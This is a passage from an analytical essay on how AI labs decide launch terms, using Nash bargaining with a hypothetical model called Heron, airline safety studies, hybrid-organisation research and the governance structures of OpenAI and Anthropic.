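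The date on which the Americans found the missiles in Cuba is a good example. On 9 September 1962 a U-2 spy plane on loan to the Chinese Nationalists went down over mainland China. The committee that planned U-2 flights met the next day, worried that losing another plane would bring demands to end the flights altogether, and decided to avoid western Cuba. No U-2 flew over that area until 14 October, when one photographed the missiles. By trying to protect its planes, the committee helped determine when President Kennedy would learn of the missiles, and so the circumstances in which he had to respond.

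A launch could go the same way. Suppose the safety team removes Heron's tool for probing networks, the lawyers hold the model back from Europe, the finance department raises the price to save computing capacity, and sales insists on the original date. Each request is reasonable, but together they lead the lab to launch an expensive model on time, in one market, without the feature its business customers were waiting for. Nobody at the lab wanted that result, though an outsider could mistake it for a strategy.

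Allison also used the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", which means that a person's job is a good guide to the position they will take. He thought it was an imperfect guide, because people bring their own convictions and obligations to a job.

A weakness of the political model is that, with enough players, private motives and accidents, it can fit almost any result after the fact. Testing it requires knowing who asked for what, which outsiders seldom know about a lab. A lab is also much smaller than the US government, and a chief executive who follows a launch closely might set its terms alone.

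### Bargaining over a delay

Suppose only two sides matter and they disagree only about timing. The commercial side wants to launch Heron now, and the safety side wants to wait 12 weeks. If they agree on a delay of *d* weeks, the commercial side's payoff is 12 − *d* and the safety side's is *d*.

The result depends on what the commercial and safety sides would each get if they couldn't agree, which is called their disagreement payoff. The commercial side's payoff, *a*, is high if the chief executive would probably launch anyway, and the safety side's payoff, *b*, is high if the safety team could take the matter to a board that would probably order more tests.

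In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to problems of this kind. He began with conditions that a reasonable bargain ought to meet. The two sides should not pass up a deal that both would prefer, and sides in identical positions should do equally well. The units in which each side measures its payoff should make no difference, and neither should removing options that the sides would have rejected anyway. Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions: choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs. For Heron, that product is

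(12 − *d* − *a*)(*d* − *b*).

Each extra week takes 1 from the first bracket and adds 1 to the second, so their sum stays the same. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Setting 12 − *d* − *a* equal to *d* − *b* gives

*d* = (12 − *a* + *b*)/2.

| Commercial side's disagreement payoff, *a* | Safety side's disagreement payoff, *b* | Delay in weeks | Commercial payoff | Safety payoff |
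|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

If neither side has a fallback, they split the 12 weeks evenly and the delay is 6 weeks. Giving only the safety side a fallback worth 4 weeks lengthens the delay to 8, while giving only the commercial side one worth 6 cuts it to 3. In general, each side gets the value of its fallback, called its disagreement payoff, plus half of what remains after both payoffs are subtracted from the total. The delay changes across these examples even though everyone's view of how dangerous Heron is stays the same.

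If the product team can ignore the safety side altogether, its disagreement payoff is 12 and the formula gives no delay. Many of the corporate ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were in nearly as weak a position as that safety side.

If *a* and *b* add up to more than 12, no delay can satisfy both sides. Overconfidence could cause this. If both sides expect the chief executive's support, the commercial side might put its fallback at 8 and the safety side might put its own at 6. At least one of them is wrong, but the talks will fail until they find out which.

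The even split also depends on every week being worth the same. Testers may find most of a model's serious flaws early, which would make later weeks worth less to the safety side. If its payoff is √*d* instead of *d*, and both disagreement payoffs are zero, the product (12 − *d*)√*d* is largest at 4 weeks. By then the safety side has about 58 percent of the benefit it would get from the full 12, so it has less reason to hold out for more.

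Nash's solution doesn't describe the haggling, and it assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. In Cyert and March's account, departments slant what they tell each other, so a real lab could miss a deal that the formula yields. The numbers are most useful for showing which way the result should move when someone's fallback changes.

### The threat to leave OpenAI

The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 shows how far a disagreement payoff can differ from formal authority. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a business that could pay investors a limited return, but left the nonprofit's board in control so that the mission would come before profit. The board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Its stated reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat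 of Perjury*).

More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. Altman returned to his job five days after the dismissal, with a reorganised board, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him later left the board.

If the talks failed, the staff had somewhere else to go, but the directors would have been left in control of a company of perhaps 70 people. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time of the talks, said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. The board's legal right to appoint a chief executive would have been worth little with so few people left to lead, so its disagreement payoff (what it would get without a deal) was close to zero.

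This also helps to explain two surprising signatures on the staff letter. Murati had taken concerns about Altman's management to the board, yet she was the first to sign. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had personally told Altman about the dismissal, and he signed too. Both details come from 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine's retelling of Karen Hao's book about the company. People can believe that a chief executive should go and still prefer his return to the company's collapse. Helen Toner, another director at the time, testified less flatteringly that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail without realising that her own position would help decide it.

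The board's stated complaint was about candour, and no launch date was at stake, so the episode should not be read as the commercial side beating the safety side. People from all over the company signed the letter, presumably for different reasons. Signing is also much easier than resigning, and nobody knows how many would have left, but the directors only had to believe that enough of them would.

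Murati's later testimony, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, bears more directly on launches. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not think he was telling the truth. Musk runs a competing lab, and this is one witness's account. If her account is right, this is a serious case of the slanted information that Cyert and March expected. A safety board is also in a weak bargaining position if executives can release a model without asking it.

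Staff still had some leverage at OpenAI in 2026. On 2 October, Lovely used a set of the company's Slack messages to report on an internal dispute that employees won (*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

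A company can replace three researchers much more easily than 700 employees. The three also argued that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Whether or not the breach occurred, the effect on a later bargain depends on what the remaining staff believe. If they think they could lose their jobs for holding out, their disagreement payoff falls. In the Heron example, a drop in *b* from 4 to 0 cuts the delay from 8 weeks to 6.

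### Trading a restriction for a launch date

Two sides that argue only about timing can do little except split the difference. If they add a second issue, they can often do better by trading, because they are unlikely to care about both equally.

Suppose Heron's risky ability is the tool for probing networks, and the lab can delay the launch, restrict the tool, or do some of each. Launching on time with everything included gives the commercial side a payoff of 14 and the safety side 0. A full delay lowers the commercial side's payoff by 10, because rivals will take customers, and raises the safety side's by 4. Restricting the tool completely lowers the commercial side's payoff by only 4, because most customers would never use it, and raises the safety side's by 10, because the tool is what worries them.

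| Terms | Commercial payoff | Safety payoff |
|---|---|---|
| On time, no restriction | 14 | 0 |
| Full delay, no restriction | 4 | 4 |
| Half the delay, half the restriction | 7 | 7 |
| On time, full restriction | 10 | 10 |
| Full delay, full restriction | 0 | 14 |

If the safety side gives up the delay entirely and the commercial side gives up the tool entirely, each side gets 10. Halving both demands looks fair but leaves each with only 7. If both disagreement payoffs are zero, the first deal is also Nash's solution, because the product of the two payoffs, 10 times 10, is larger than for any other row or any mixture of rows.

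The reason is that the commercial side gives up 2.5 points for every point the safety side gains from delay, but only 0.4 for every point the safety side gains from restriction. As long as the deal includes some delay and the tool is not fully restricted, both sides can gain by swapping a little delay for a little more restriction.

Labs that bargain in this way should therefore announce restricted launches more often than half-length delays, if the numbers usually look like these. That may often be the case, because a delay holds back the whole product, including the harmless uses customers want, while a restriction can apply only to the part that frightens people.

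The numbers could also be reversed. If a lab sells security tools, the risky ability may be the product, and removing it could cost the lab more than waiting. The safety side might also worry mainly about undiscovered flaws, which more testing could reveal but restricting one known tool would not fix. Suppose the commercial side loses 4 from a full delay and 10 from a full restriction, while the safety side gains 10 from the delay and 4 from the restriction. The best deal is then to wait the full period and launch with everything included. OpenAI's growing interest in the security business may make some of its disputes fit this pattern.

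Disagreement payoffs still matter when there are two issues. If an appeal to the chief executive would give the commercial side 12 and the safety side nothing, Nash's solution is to launch on time with only a quarter of the restriction, which gives the commercial side 13 and the safety side 2.5. Outsiders would still see a restricted launch, perhaps one in which the tool refuses the most dangerous requests and accepts the rest.

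A safety team has another reason to be wary of the trade, because a lab can lift a restriction a month after launch but can't take back extra weeks of testing once they have happened. The promise to keep the restriction is a policy commitment of the kind Cyert and March described, and the team can't go to court to enforce it. If the team expects the restriction to last only half as long as promised, it may value the restriction at 5 instead of 10. Even at 5, restriction is still the easier concession to make, but the safety side has more reason to ask for some delay as well.

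The trade also gives both sides a reason to bluff. A safety team that cares little about the date can pretend to care a lot, then give up the delay in return for a tighter restriction. Sales can do the same with a feature that few customers want. A chief executive who discounts both sides' claims may split every issue evenly, which looks fair, and miss the deal worth 10 to each side.

### What airlines do about profit and safety

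Airlines have to pursue profit and safety at the same time, and their accidents are easier to count than quarrels in AI labs. In a 2019 paper, Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve studied how airlines respond after a crash. They describe this work in the INSEAD Knowledge article *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*.

They combined accident records from around the world with data on the passenger aircraft that airlines bought and sold. They counted only "hull losses", accidents after which an aircraft can never fly again. Airlines can respond to such an accident by selling models they consider less safe and buying more reliable ones. This is expensive, because they tend to sell at a discount and buy at a premium.

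Gaba and Greve found that less profitable airlines were more likely to sell aircraft in response to safety problems, even though richer airlines could better afford to. Among airlines with better than average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent after a hull loss, compared with 29 percent for those with high profits. Among airlines with poor safety records, the less profitable ones were 50 percent more likely to sell aircraft. Bad press about a model also affected sales, though less than accident rates did, and the less profitable airlines were again quicker to sell.

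Gaba and Greve explain that when an airline is doing badly on both safety and profit, managers respond more strongly to the problem they think could put the company out of business. A profitable airline can survive another crash and the scandal that follows, but a struggling one might not. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of attending to goals in turn, in which a firm looks after safety only once profits are healthy.

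Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University, studied when airline accidents happen. The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) reports that he based the study on the behavioural theory of the firm, which Cyert and March founded. Madsen analysed 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a sample that Dawn (2015) describes as all the large commercial carriers of the period. The National Transportation Safety Board recorded 915 accidents in those years, from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane.

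Accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target. They became about 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that its results moved above or below the target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. If that effect compounds, an airline 30 percent above or below its target would be about a fifth less likely to have an accident than one exactly on it. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents recorded by the Federal Aviation Administration.

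Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target. He thinks people take risks to achieve goals without noticing that they are doing so. The pattern fits acceptable-level rules. If an airline is just short of its target, a slightly quicker inspection might help it get there. An airline far above the target has slack, and a small saving won't be enough for one far below it.

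The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Replacing part of a fleet is a rare and costly decision that senior managers make with a recent crash in mind. An accident rate reflects thousands of small choices by mechanics, pilots and schedulers, most of whom are not thinking about the company's survival. An airline could become careless while pursuing a target and then react strongly to the crash that followed. Gaba and Greve similarly suggest that senior managers may suspect cost-cutting elsewhere has made the airline less safe, and replace aircraft to compensate.

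An older study partly conflicts with Madsen's. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits went with more accidents, especially at the smaller carriers. The results may differ partly because Rose measured how profitable an airline was, while Madsen measured how far it was from its own target. An airline that never earns much may set a modest target and hit it every year, in which case both sets of results would predict more accidents. They conflict for an airline that falls far below its target, where Madsen's results predict fewer accidents and Rose's predict more. The industry may also have changed between the two studies, since Rose's data end in 1986 and Madsen's begin in 1990.

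None of the three studies was an experiment, so something else about struggling airlines might explain part of each result. But all three found that safety varied with a company's finances, even though the industry is strictly regulated and has a strong interest in avoiding crashes.

Madsen expects to see the same pattern in nuclear power, mining and shipping, though he did not examine data from them. Applying it to AI labs is a bigger extrapolation. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and no public body has decades of records on their accidents. An airline loses its own aircraft and passengers in a crash, while the victims of a misused model may have no connection to the lab that built it. An airline also has a profit goal, but a lab may care more about revenue growth, a rival's latest model or its share price, so it is unclear which target matters.

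If Madsen's pattern did carry over, the riskiest time would be when a lab was just short of a widely watched target, such as in the last weeks of a quarter before a share sale. Gaba and Greve's results are harder to transfer because they depend on what managers think could destroy the company. Airline managers fear another crash. If a lab's executives are more afraid of being overtaken than of a safety incident, then by the same logic a struggling lab would speed up.

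## Firms that pursue a mission and a profit

OpenAI and Anthropic have a legal commitment to benefit humanity that might one day require them to turn down profitable work, whereas an airline has a selfish reason to avoid crashes. An organisation that pursues both a social mission and commercial income is called a hybrid organisation. Julie Battilana, who studies hybrids at Harvard, discussed them with Devex, a news outlet on international development, which gives the example of Los Andes, a Bolivian lender to the poor. Charities that sell things and lenders that serve the poor had divided aims long before AI labs did, and researchers have followed some of them closely.

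### Drift and open changes of mission

Mission drift happens when goals that bring in money gradually replace an organization's founding mission. Suppose a lender sets out to serve street traders and finds that a $5,000 loan costs little more to administer than a $200 one. Loan officers with targets to meet start looking for bigger borrowers, and ten years later the typical client owns a shop with six employees. Nobody decided to abandon the street traders, who are still in the mission statement.

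The board could have changed the lender's mission openly by voting to serve small businesses instead and telling the donors. The traders would have been no better off, but the donors would have known when the change happened and whom to complain to.

OpenAI's history is harder to classify. In 2015 it set out to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped those words in 2019, when it began to take investors' money. Its mission was then to build artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) "that is safe and benefits all of humanity". Since 2025 the mission has been to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The new wording omits "safe", although the charter still says the company may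 support safe development.

Greg Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had "innovated so much on corporate structure" around a mission that is "invariant". The promise to benefit humanity has survived in every version of the mission statement. OpenAI made each change to the wording publicly, but the total change between 2015 and 2025 is larger than any single change it proposed. Mission statements alone can't show whether the company's conduct drifted too.

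### Two Bolivian lenders

Microfinance organisations make very small loans to people ordinary banks turn away. Battilana and Dorado (2010), in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations*, compared two of the first commercial ones, Banco Solidario and Los Andes. Each needed loan officers who could judge credit risk and cared about poor clients, but hardly anyone in Bolivia had experience of both.

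Banco Solidario hired some people from banking and others from social work, expecting them to learn from each other. Instead, they split into camps, and their quarrels got in the way of the bank's business. Los Andes mostly hired young graduates with little work experience and trained them all to be good loan officers, and it had much less trouble of this kind.

Battilana and Dorado concluded that a new kind of hybrid lasts only if its members share an identity that balances the two aims, and that hiring and training are the most important early ways to create one. Two lenders in one country are limited evidence for this conclusion, since they differed in more than their hiring. The explanation is still plausible, because a loan repaid on time is good for both the borrower and the bank. Staff who took pride in making such loans served both aims without having to debate them.

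Frontier labs look more like Banco Solidario, because they hire both experienced salespeople from software companies and researchers who have spent years worrying about dangerous AI. A lab could still try to build a shared sense of craft, for example by teaching everyone that a well-tested model is a well-made one. If it succeeded, its staff might all propose the same cautious launch, and an outsider would see balanced terms even though nobody had bargained over them.

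### Four French enterprises

Work-integration enterprises hire people who have been out of work for a long time, sell what they produce, and try to move them into ordinary jobs. *Inside the Hybrid Organization* (2013), by Anne-Claire Pache and Filipe Santos, compares four of these enterprises in France. Earlier research suggested that an organisation facing two competing sets of demands would either blend them or decouple, meaning it would adopt a policy or structure for show without changing how it works.

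Pache and Santos found that the four enterprises mostly combined whole practices from the charitable and commercial worlds. An enterprise might, for instance, have a charity's legal form and use a company's standard procedures at every site. This let the enterprises satisfy both charitable and commercial outsiders without keeping up a pretence or negotiating at length.

In the French study, one side's approach usually prevailed on each issue, and the balance appeared only across the whole organisation. If conflict normally led to a middle course, most of these practices would have been mixtures. By analogy, a lab in conflict over the imaginary model Heron would be more likely to launch on time with the risky tool removed than to accept half the delay and half the restriction. That is also the deal that left both sides better off in the bargaining example, so the study is consistent with bargains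 that cover several issues, but it is evidence against the assumption that two opposing demands will naturally meet in the middle. If one side wanted a six-week delay, the other wanted none, and the lab announces three weeks, the conflict alone doesn't explain the compromise.

The comparison is limited because it draws on only four enterprises, all in a field that depends heavily on public support. Blends may also be more common in announcements than in organisational structures, since it is easier to compromise on a launch date than on a legal form.

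Pache and Santos also found that enterprises with commercial origins adopted more charitable practices than comparable ones with charitable origins. They suggest that the commercial newcomers had more to prove, and call this pattern a "Trojan horse". A lab could similarly restrict a model mainly to reassure officials and critics, even if nobody inside the lab had asked for it.

### Why a founder would give up the profits

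A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it, a rule economists call the non-distribution constraint. In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001), Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer showed that a completely selfish founder, and not only an idealist, might accept this rule because it makes a promise of quality easier to believe.

Suppose the founder runs a care home. Families will pay $500 a week for good care or $250 for poor care, but they can't check which kind their relatives receive. Good care costs $200 to provide and poor care costs $100, so cutting corners saves $100. It also gives the founder a bad conscience, which feels like losing $70. A founder who keeps the whole saving therefore still gains $30. Families expect this and pay only $250, which leaves the founder with at most $150.

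In a nonprofit, the founder can enjoy a surplus only indirectly, through a nicer office or a lighter workload. If each dollar of surplus is worth 60 cents to the founder in this form, cutting corners brings a benefit worth $60 but guilt equivalent to losing $70, so the founder provides good care. Families can now safely pay $500. The surplus is $300, which is worth $180 to the founder, more than the $150 an owner could make.

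An AI lab has a similar problem, because outsiders can't easily tell whether it has skimped on safety. The families who would suffer from poor care in the care home also pay for that care, but many of the people a dangerous model could harm will never be customers of the lab, so they can't reward it for being trustworthy. The argument works better for donors and for researchers who care about the mission, since both have something to give and a reason to fear that the founders will exploit them.

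The constraint also makes it harder to raise money, because a nonprofit has no shares to sell. OpenAI's directors soon found that donations would not pay for their plans.

### Amoral drift

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, explains how a listed company could lose its social commitments even if most of its owners share them, a process they call amoral drift. A 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, sets out their reasoning and applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic.

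1. Governments can't regulate every kind of harm, and some harm is much cheaper to avoid than to clean up. It therefore matters what companies choose to do.
2. Shareholders object to a harmful act only as far as they feel responsible for it.
3. In a company with many shareholders, one person's votes almost never decide anything, so hardly anyone feels responsible.
4. A bidder who plans to make the company more profitable and more harmful can therefore buy it, even from people who dislike the plan.
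5. Directors who want to stay in control make the harmful change themselves before a bidder can. Many also believe that they have a legal duty to maximise the share price, so they may do it with no bidder in sight.

An example shows how the third and fourth steps work. A shareholder would gain $200 by selling to the bidder but would give up $500 to stop the harm. If this shareholder alone decided, the bid would fail. But if their shares have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, the expected value to them of refusing is half a cent, far less than the $200 they would gain by selling. Every shareholder could reason this way, and the company would be sold even though all of them objected.

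When the Harvard chapter appeared, neither lab had many small shareholders or needed to fear a hostile bid, and both had shielded their boards from investors. The chapter argues that the labs guarded against the wrong group. It uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in a company that can't function without them. Ordinary investors who are unhappy can sell their shares, but a research team can leave and a supplier can withhold computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

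OpenAI staff sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter interprets the staff revolt of November 2023 through the staff's financial stake in the company, although it presents its account of what happened as speculation.

The chapter also considers changing how labs pay their staff. A lab could give staff more shares if it met safety goals over three years and fewer if it didn't. But this would require measuring safety, with the difficulties that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, and some dangers might emerge long after staff had received the shares. A lab could also issue bonds that it need not repay if it keeps its social promises. The money would let it pay staff in cash instead of shares, provided enough investors were willing to buy the bonds. The chapter concludes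 that drift may be inevitable.

Fried and Reiter accept that a mission's guardians may do too little, but they object that guardians may also do too much. These guardians choose their own successors, answer to nobody, and can overrule investors. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with the power to protect the company's social mission, and for about 20 years they settled disputes in private. Then, in July 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight. In 2022, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.

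Fried and Reiter think that OpenAI's directors similarly damaged their own cause when they dismissed Altman. He soon returned, and several safety-minded researchers later left. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with such guardians, so two failures don't establish a rate. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. In both accounts, the staff played the decisive role at OpenAI. The objection is strongest against the view that a mission erodes while its guardians do nothing, because these guardians acted and then lost.

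A more basic problem is the assumption that staff with shares will press for profit. If Andrew Freedman was right that OpenAI's pause in August 2026 kept researchers from leaving, then people who owned part of the company were using their bargaining power to push for caution. Shares give employees a reason to want growth, but employees choose how to use that power, and some of them joined for the mission.

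### The legal forms as compromises

The labs' legal structures are compromises, like some of their announcements, but they last for years. Each structure gave something to investors and staff, who wanted a share of the profits, and to people worried about the mission, who wanted a way to stop the company when profit and mission conflicted.

| Arrangement | For investors and staff | For the mission | Who can enforce the mission's part |
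|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019 | A share of profits up to a limit | Nonprofit control, and the profits above the limit | The nonprofit's directors and state attorneys general |
| OpenAI's announcement, May 2025 | An end to the limit | Continued nonprofit control | Attorneys general, by objecting to the final plan |
| OpenAI's recapitalisation, October 2025 | Ordinary shares | Power to appoint the board, and a veto on safety matters | The nonprofit and attorneys general |
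| Anthropic's public-benefit status | Ordinary shares | Freedom for directors to put the mission first | Shareholders, who would rarely win |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 | A way to remove the trustees | A board majority chosen by people with no financial stake | The company and large, long-standing shareholders |

### OpenAI from 2019 to 2026

To take $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, OpenAI moved its staff and business into a new company that its nonprofit controlled. Investors agreed to cap their returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

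In the care-home example, the founder values every dollar of surplus at less than a dollar. Under a profit cap, by contrast, investors keep every dollar up to the cap and nothing beyond it, so until they reach it they have the same reason as any other investor to want an early launch. The cap therefore weakens the profit motive only for investors who expect to reach it, and its main effect is to decide who receives an enormous fortune if the company ever makes one. The protection against a reckless launch came from the nonprofit's control of the company, and when most of the staff threatened to leave, that control proved weaker than it had looked.

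In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to remove its cap on investors' returns and reduce the nonprofit to a large shareholder without control. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on ending the cap. In May 2025 OpenAI said it would still remove the cap, but the nonprofit would stay in charge. It told employees that it had changed course after talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who would have had to approve the nonprofit's loss of control.

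The investors got the change they had made a condition of investing, and the plan's opponents got the nonprofit control they cared most about. This looks like a trade across two issues, with neither side accepting a partial cap or partial control. But it was only partly OpenAI's own compromise. If the attorneys general would have blocked the first plan, any deal had to keep the nonprofit in control, much as a launch has to follow a regulator's restrictions.

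OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors, like Anthropic's, must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares and the right to more if the company reached a certain value. Microsoft held 27 percent, and other investors and staff held the remaining 47 percent.

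Several of the conditions the attorneys general attached directly affect launches. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation appoints all the directors, most of whom must be independent of management. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove at most a third of the board in any year.

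On paper, this puts the safety side at OpenAI in a very strong position when it disagrees with the product team, because the committee can halt a release without persuading that team. But the strength of that position depends on a few people. When the structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, though the committee's chair isn't allowed to. If the committee never used its power, the attorneys general could step in, but hardly anyone else could sue, and Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, resources or political influence to intervene effectively.

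The Foundation also has money at stake. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, its 26 percent stake would be worth about $220 billion, which its directors could spend on causes they care about. Fried and Reiter expect this to make the directors somewhat less willing to sacrifice profit. They also think the current directors are unlikely to repeat the events of 2023, partly because rivals have caught up. If OpenAI held back a model, another lab might release something similar.

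The lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, threatened to undo the conversion. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case without settling whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing the next month, but said that it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It explained that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. By December, the press was reporting a possible listing in 2027.

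Going public would bring in the small shareholders in Hart and Zingales's argument, but probably not the takeover threat. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined, the Foundation keeps a majority of the votes in board elections as long as it owns one share of a special class. A bidder who bought every share on the market still could not choose a single director. Pressure for profit would have to come from something else, such as the company's need for capital or its staff's pay.

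### Anthropic's trustees, founders and shareholders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its charter does not require directors to ignore profit on safety questions. They are free to decide how to weigh profit, mission and the interests of others. Under Delaware law, their decision stands if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that at least one sensible person might approve. Public-benefit status therefore protects directors who put profit first almost as well as those who put safety first.

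Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form lets directors balance public and private interests but does not "align their incentives with the interests of the general public". So in 2023 it created the Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. As Anthropic raised money, the number of directors the Trust could elect grew in stages from one of five to four of seven. In April 2026 its choices included an insider, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder.

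Investors got what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and presumably remove the trustees. The size of the required majority is secret, but it rises over time. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use this power while humanity was plainly in danger, and expect it mainly to make trustees avoid decisions investors would find unreasonable.

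The means of enforcing the Trust also favour investors. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who cost the company money, but are unlikely to sue trustees who let it launch something profitable and unsafe.

The stock-market listing also gave the co-founders power. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic said it would issue a single special share to a company that its seven co-founders control. The share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Other employees receive a class of shares that can vote on only a few matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and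 that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

On 18 November, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, with trading due to begin on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The company was selling about 956 million new shares to raise roughly $79 billion before fees. The price was higher than expected and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

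The new shareholders have little formal control, since the Trust chooses most of the board and the founders can outvote everyone else on the remaining seats. This blocks the hostile bid in Hart and Zingales's fourth step. It also weakens the third step, because the founders know their votes are decisive. But each founder appeared to own a little under 2 percent of the company in early 2026, so they have billions of dollars at stake as well as a reputation for caution. The risk from staff who own shares, discussed in the Harvard chapter, also applies here if Mowshowitz is right that employees can help the founders overrule the Trust.

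Small shareholders did gain one legal right. In Delaware, shareholders can sue over how the directors of an unlisted public benefit corporation balance their duties only if they hold at least 2 percent of the company, which would be a $30 billion stake at Anthropic's new valuation. Once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. Shareholders could sue for more attention to the mission or to profit. Either suit would probably fail, but it could force directors to explain a launch decision in court.

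The two labs' oversight bodies would also have different powers in a dispute over a launch date. OpenAI's committee can stop a release directly. Anthropic's Trust must approve certain releases under the company's safety policy, but that policy is voluntary. The Trust has a firmer power to replace directors, but that would be a slow and drastic way to get a few more weeks of testing.

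## What an announcement can and cannot reveal about the dispute behind it

Outsiders rarely see a lab's launch plans or the arguments over them. They see the announcement, and if its terms look like a middle course, they often infer that two groups fought and settled. The reasoning runs:

1. The terms lie between what two groups in the lab wanted.
2. A firm with only one goal would not choose such terms.
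3. Therefore the terms came from a bargain between the groups.

Outsiders usually know what a lab decided but not what each group inside it wanted. Suppose the imaginary model Heron launches three weeks late. The safety team may have wanted six weeks and sales no delay, or the safety team may have asked for three weeks and got all of them. An outsider who infers the demands from the delay will see a compromise in both cases.

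A firm with one goal can also choose a middle course. Suppose a lab cares only about profit, and each week of delay costs it $20 million in sales. The first week of testing is expected to save $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the second $35 million, the third $25 million and the fourth $15 million. The lab will test for three weeks and then launch, even if nobody there cares about safety for its own sake.

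The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true, because the one person making the firm's decision may hold both of its goals.

### One person can choose the middle

In the earlier bargaining example, two sides that would each get nothing without an agreement settled on the delay *d* that maximises (12 − *d*) × *d*, which is 6 weeks. Now suppose a chief executive who values both an early launch and thorough testing decides alone, and scores each possible delay by multiplying the weeks saved by the weeks of testing. This is the same formula, so the chief executive also picks 6 weeks and publishes the same announcement.

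A single chooser can match the other bargains too. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the chief executive gives to testing, and let the score be

(12 − *d*)^(1−*w*) × *d*^*w*.

The best delay is then 12*w* weeks. When the safety side had a fallback worth 4 weeks, the bargain produced a delay of 8 weeks, which a chief executive with a weight of 2/3 would also choose. When only the commercial side had a fallback, worth 6 weeks, the delay was 3 weeks, which matches a weight of 1/4. Some weight fits every delay between 0 and 12 weeks, so no single launch date can rule out the single-chooser explanation, in which the chief executive alone sets the delay.

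If the chief executive gives each week of testing one fixed value and each week of earlier launch another, the best delay is either 0 or 12 weeks, unless the two values are equal. The chief executive would prefer a delay in between only if they thought, as they reasonably could, that the first weeks of testing matter more than the last, or that each further week of delay loses more sales than the week before.

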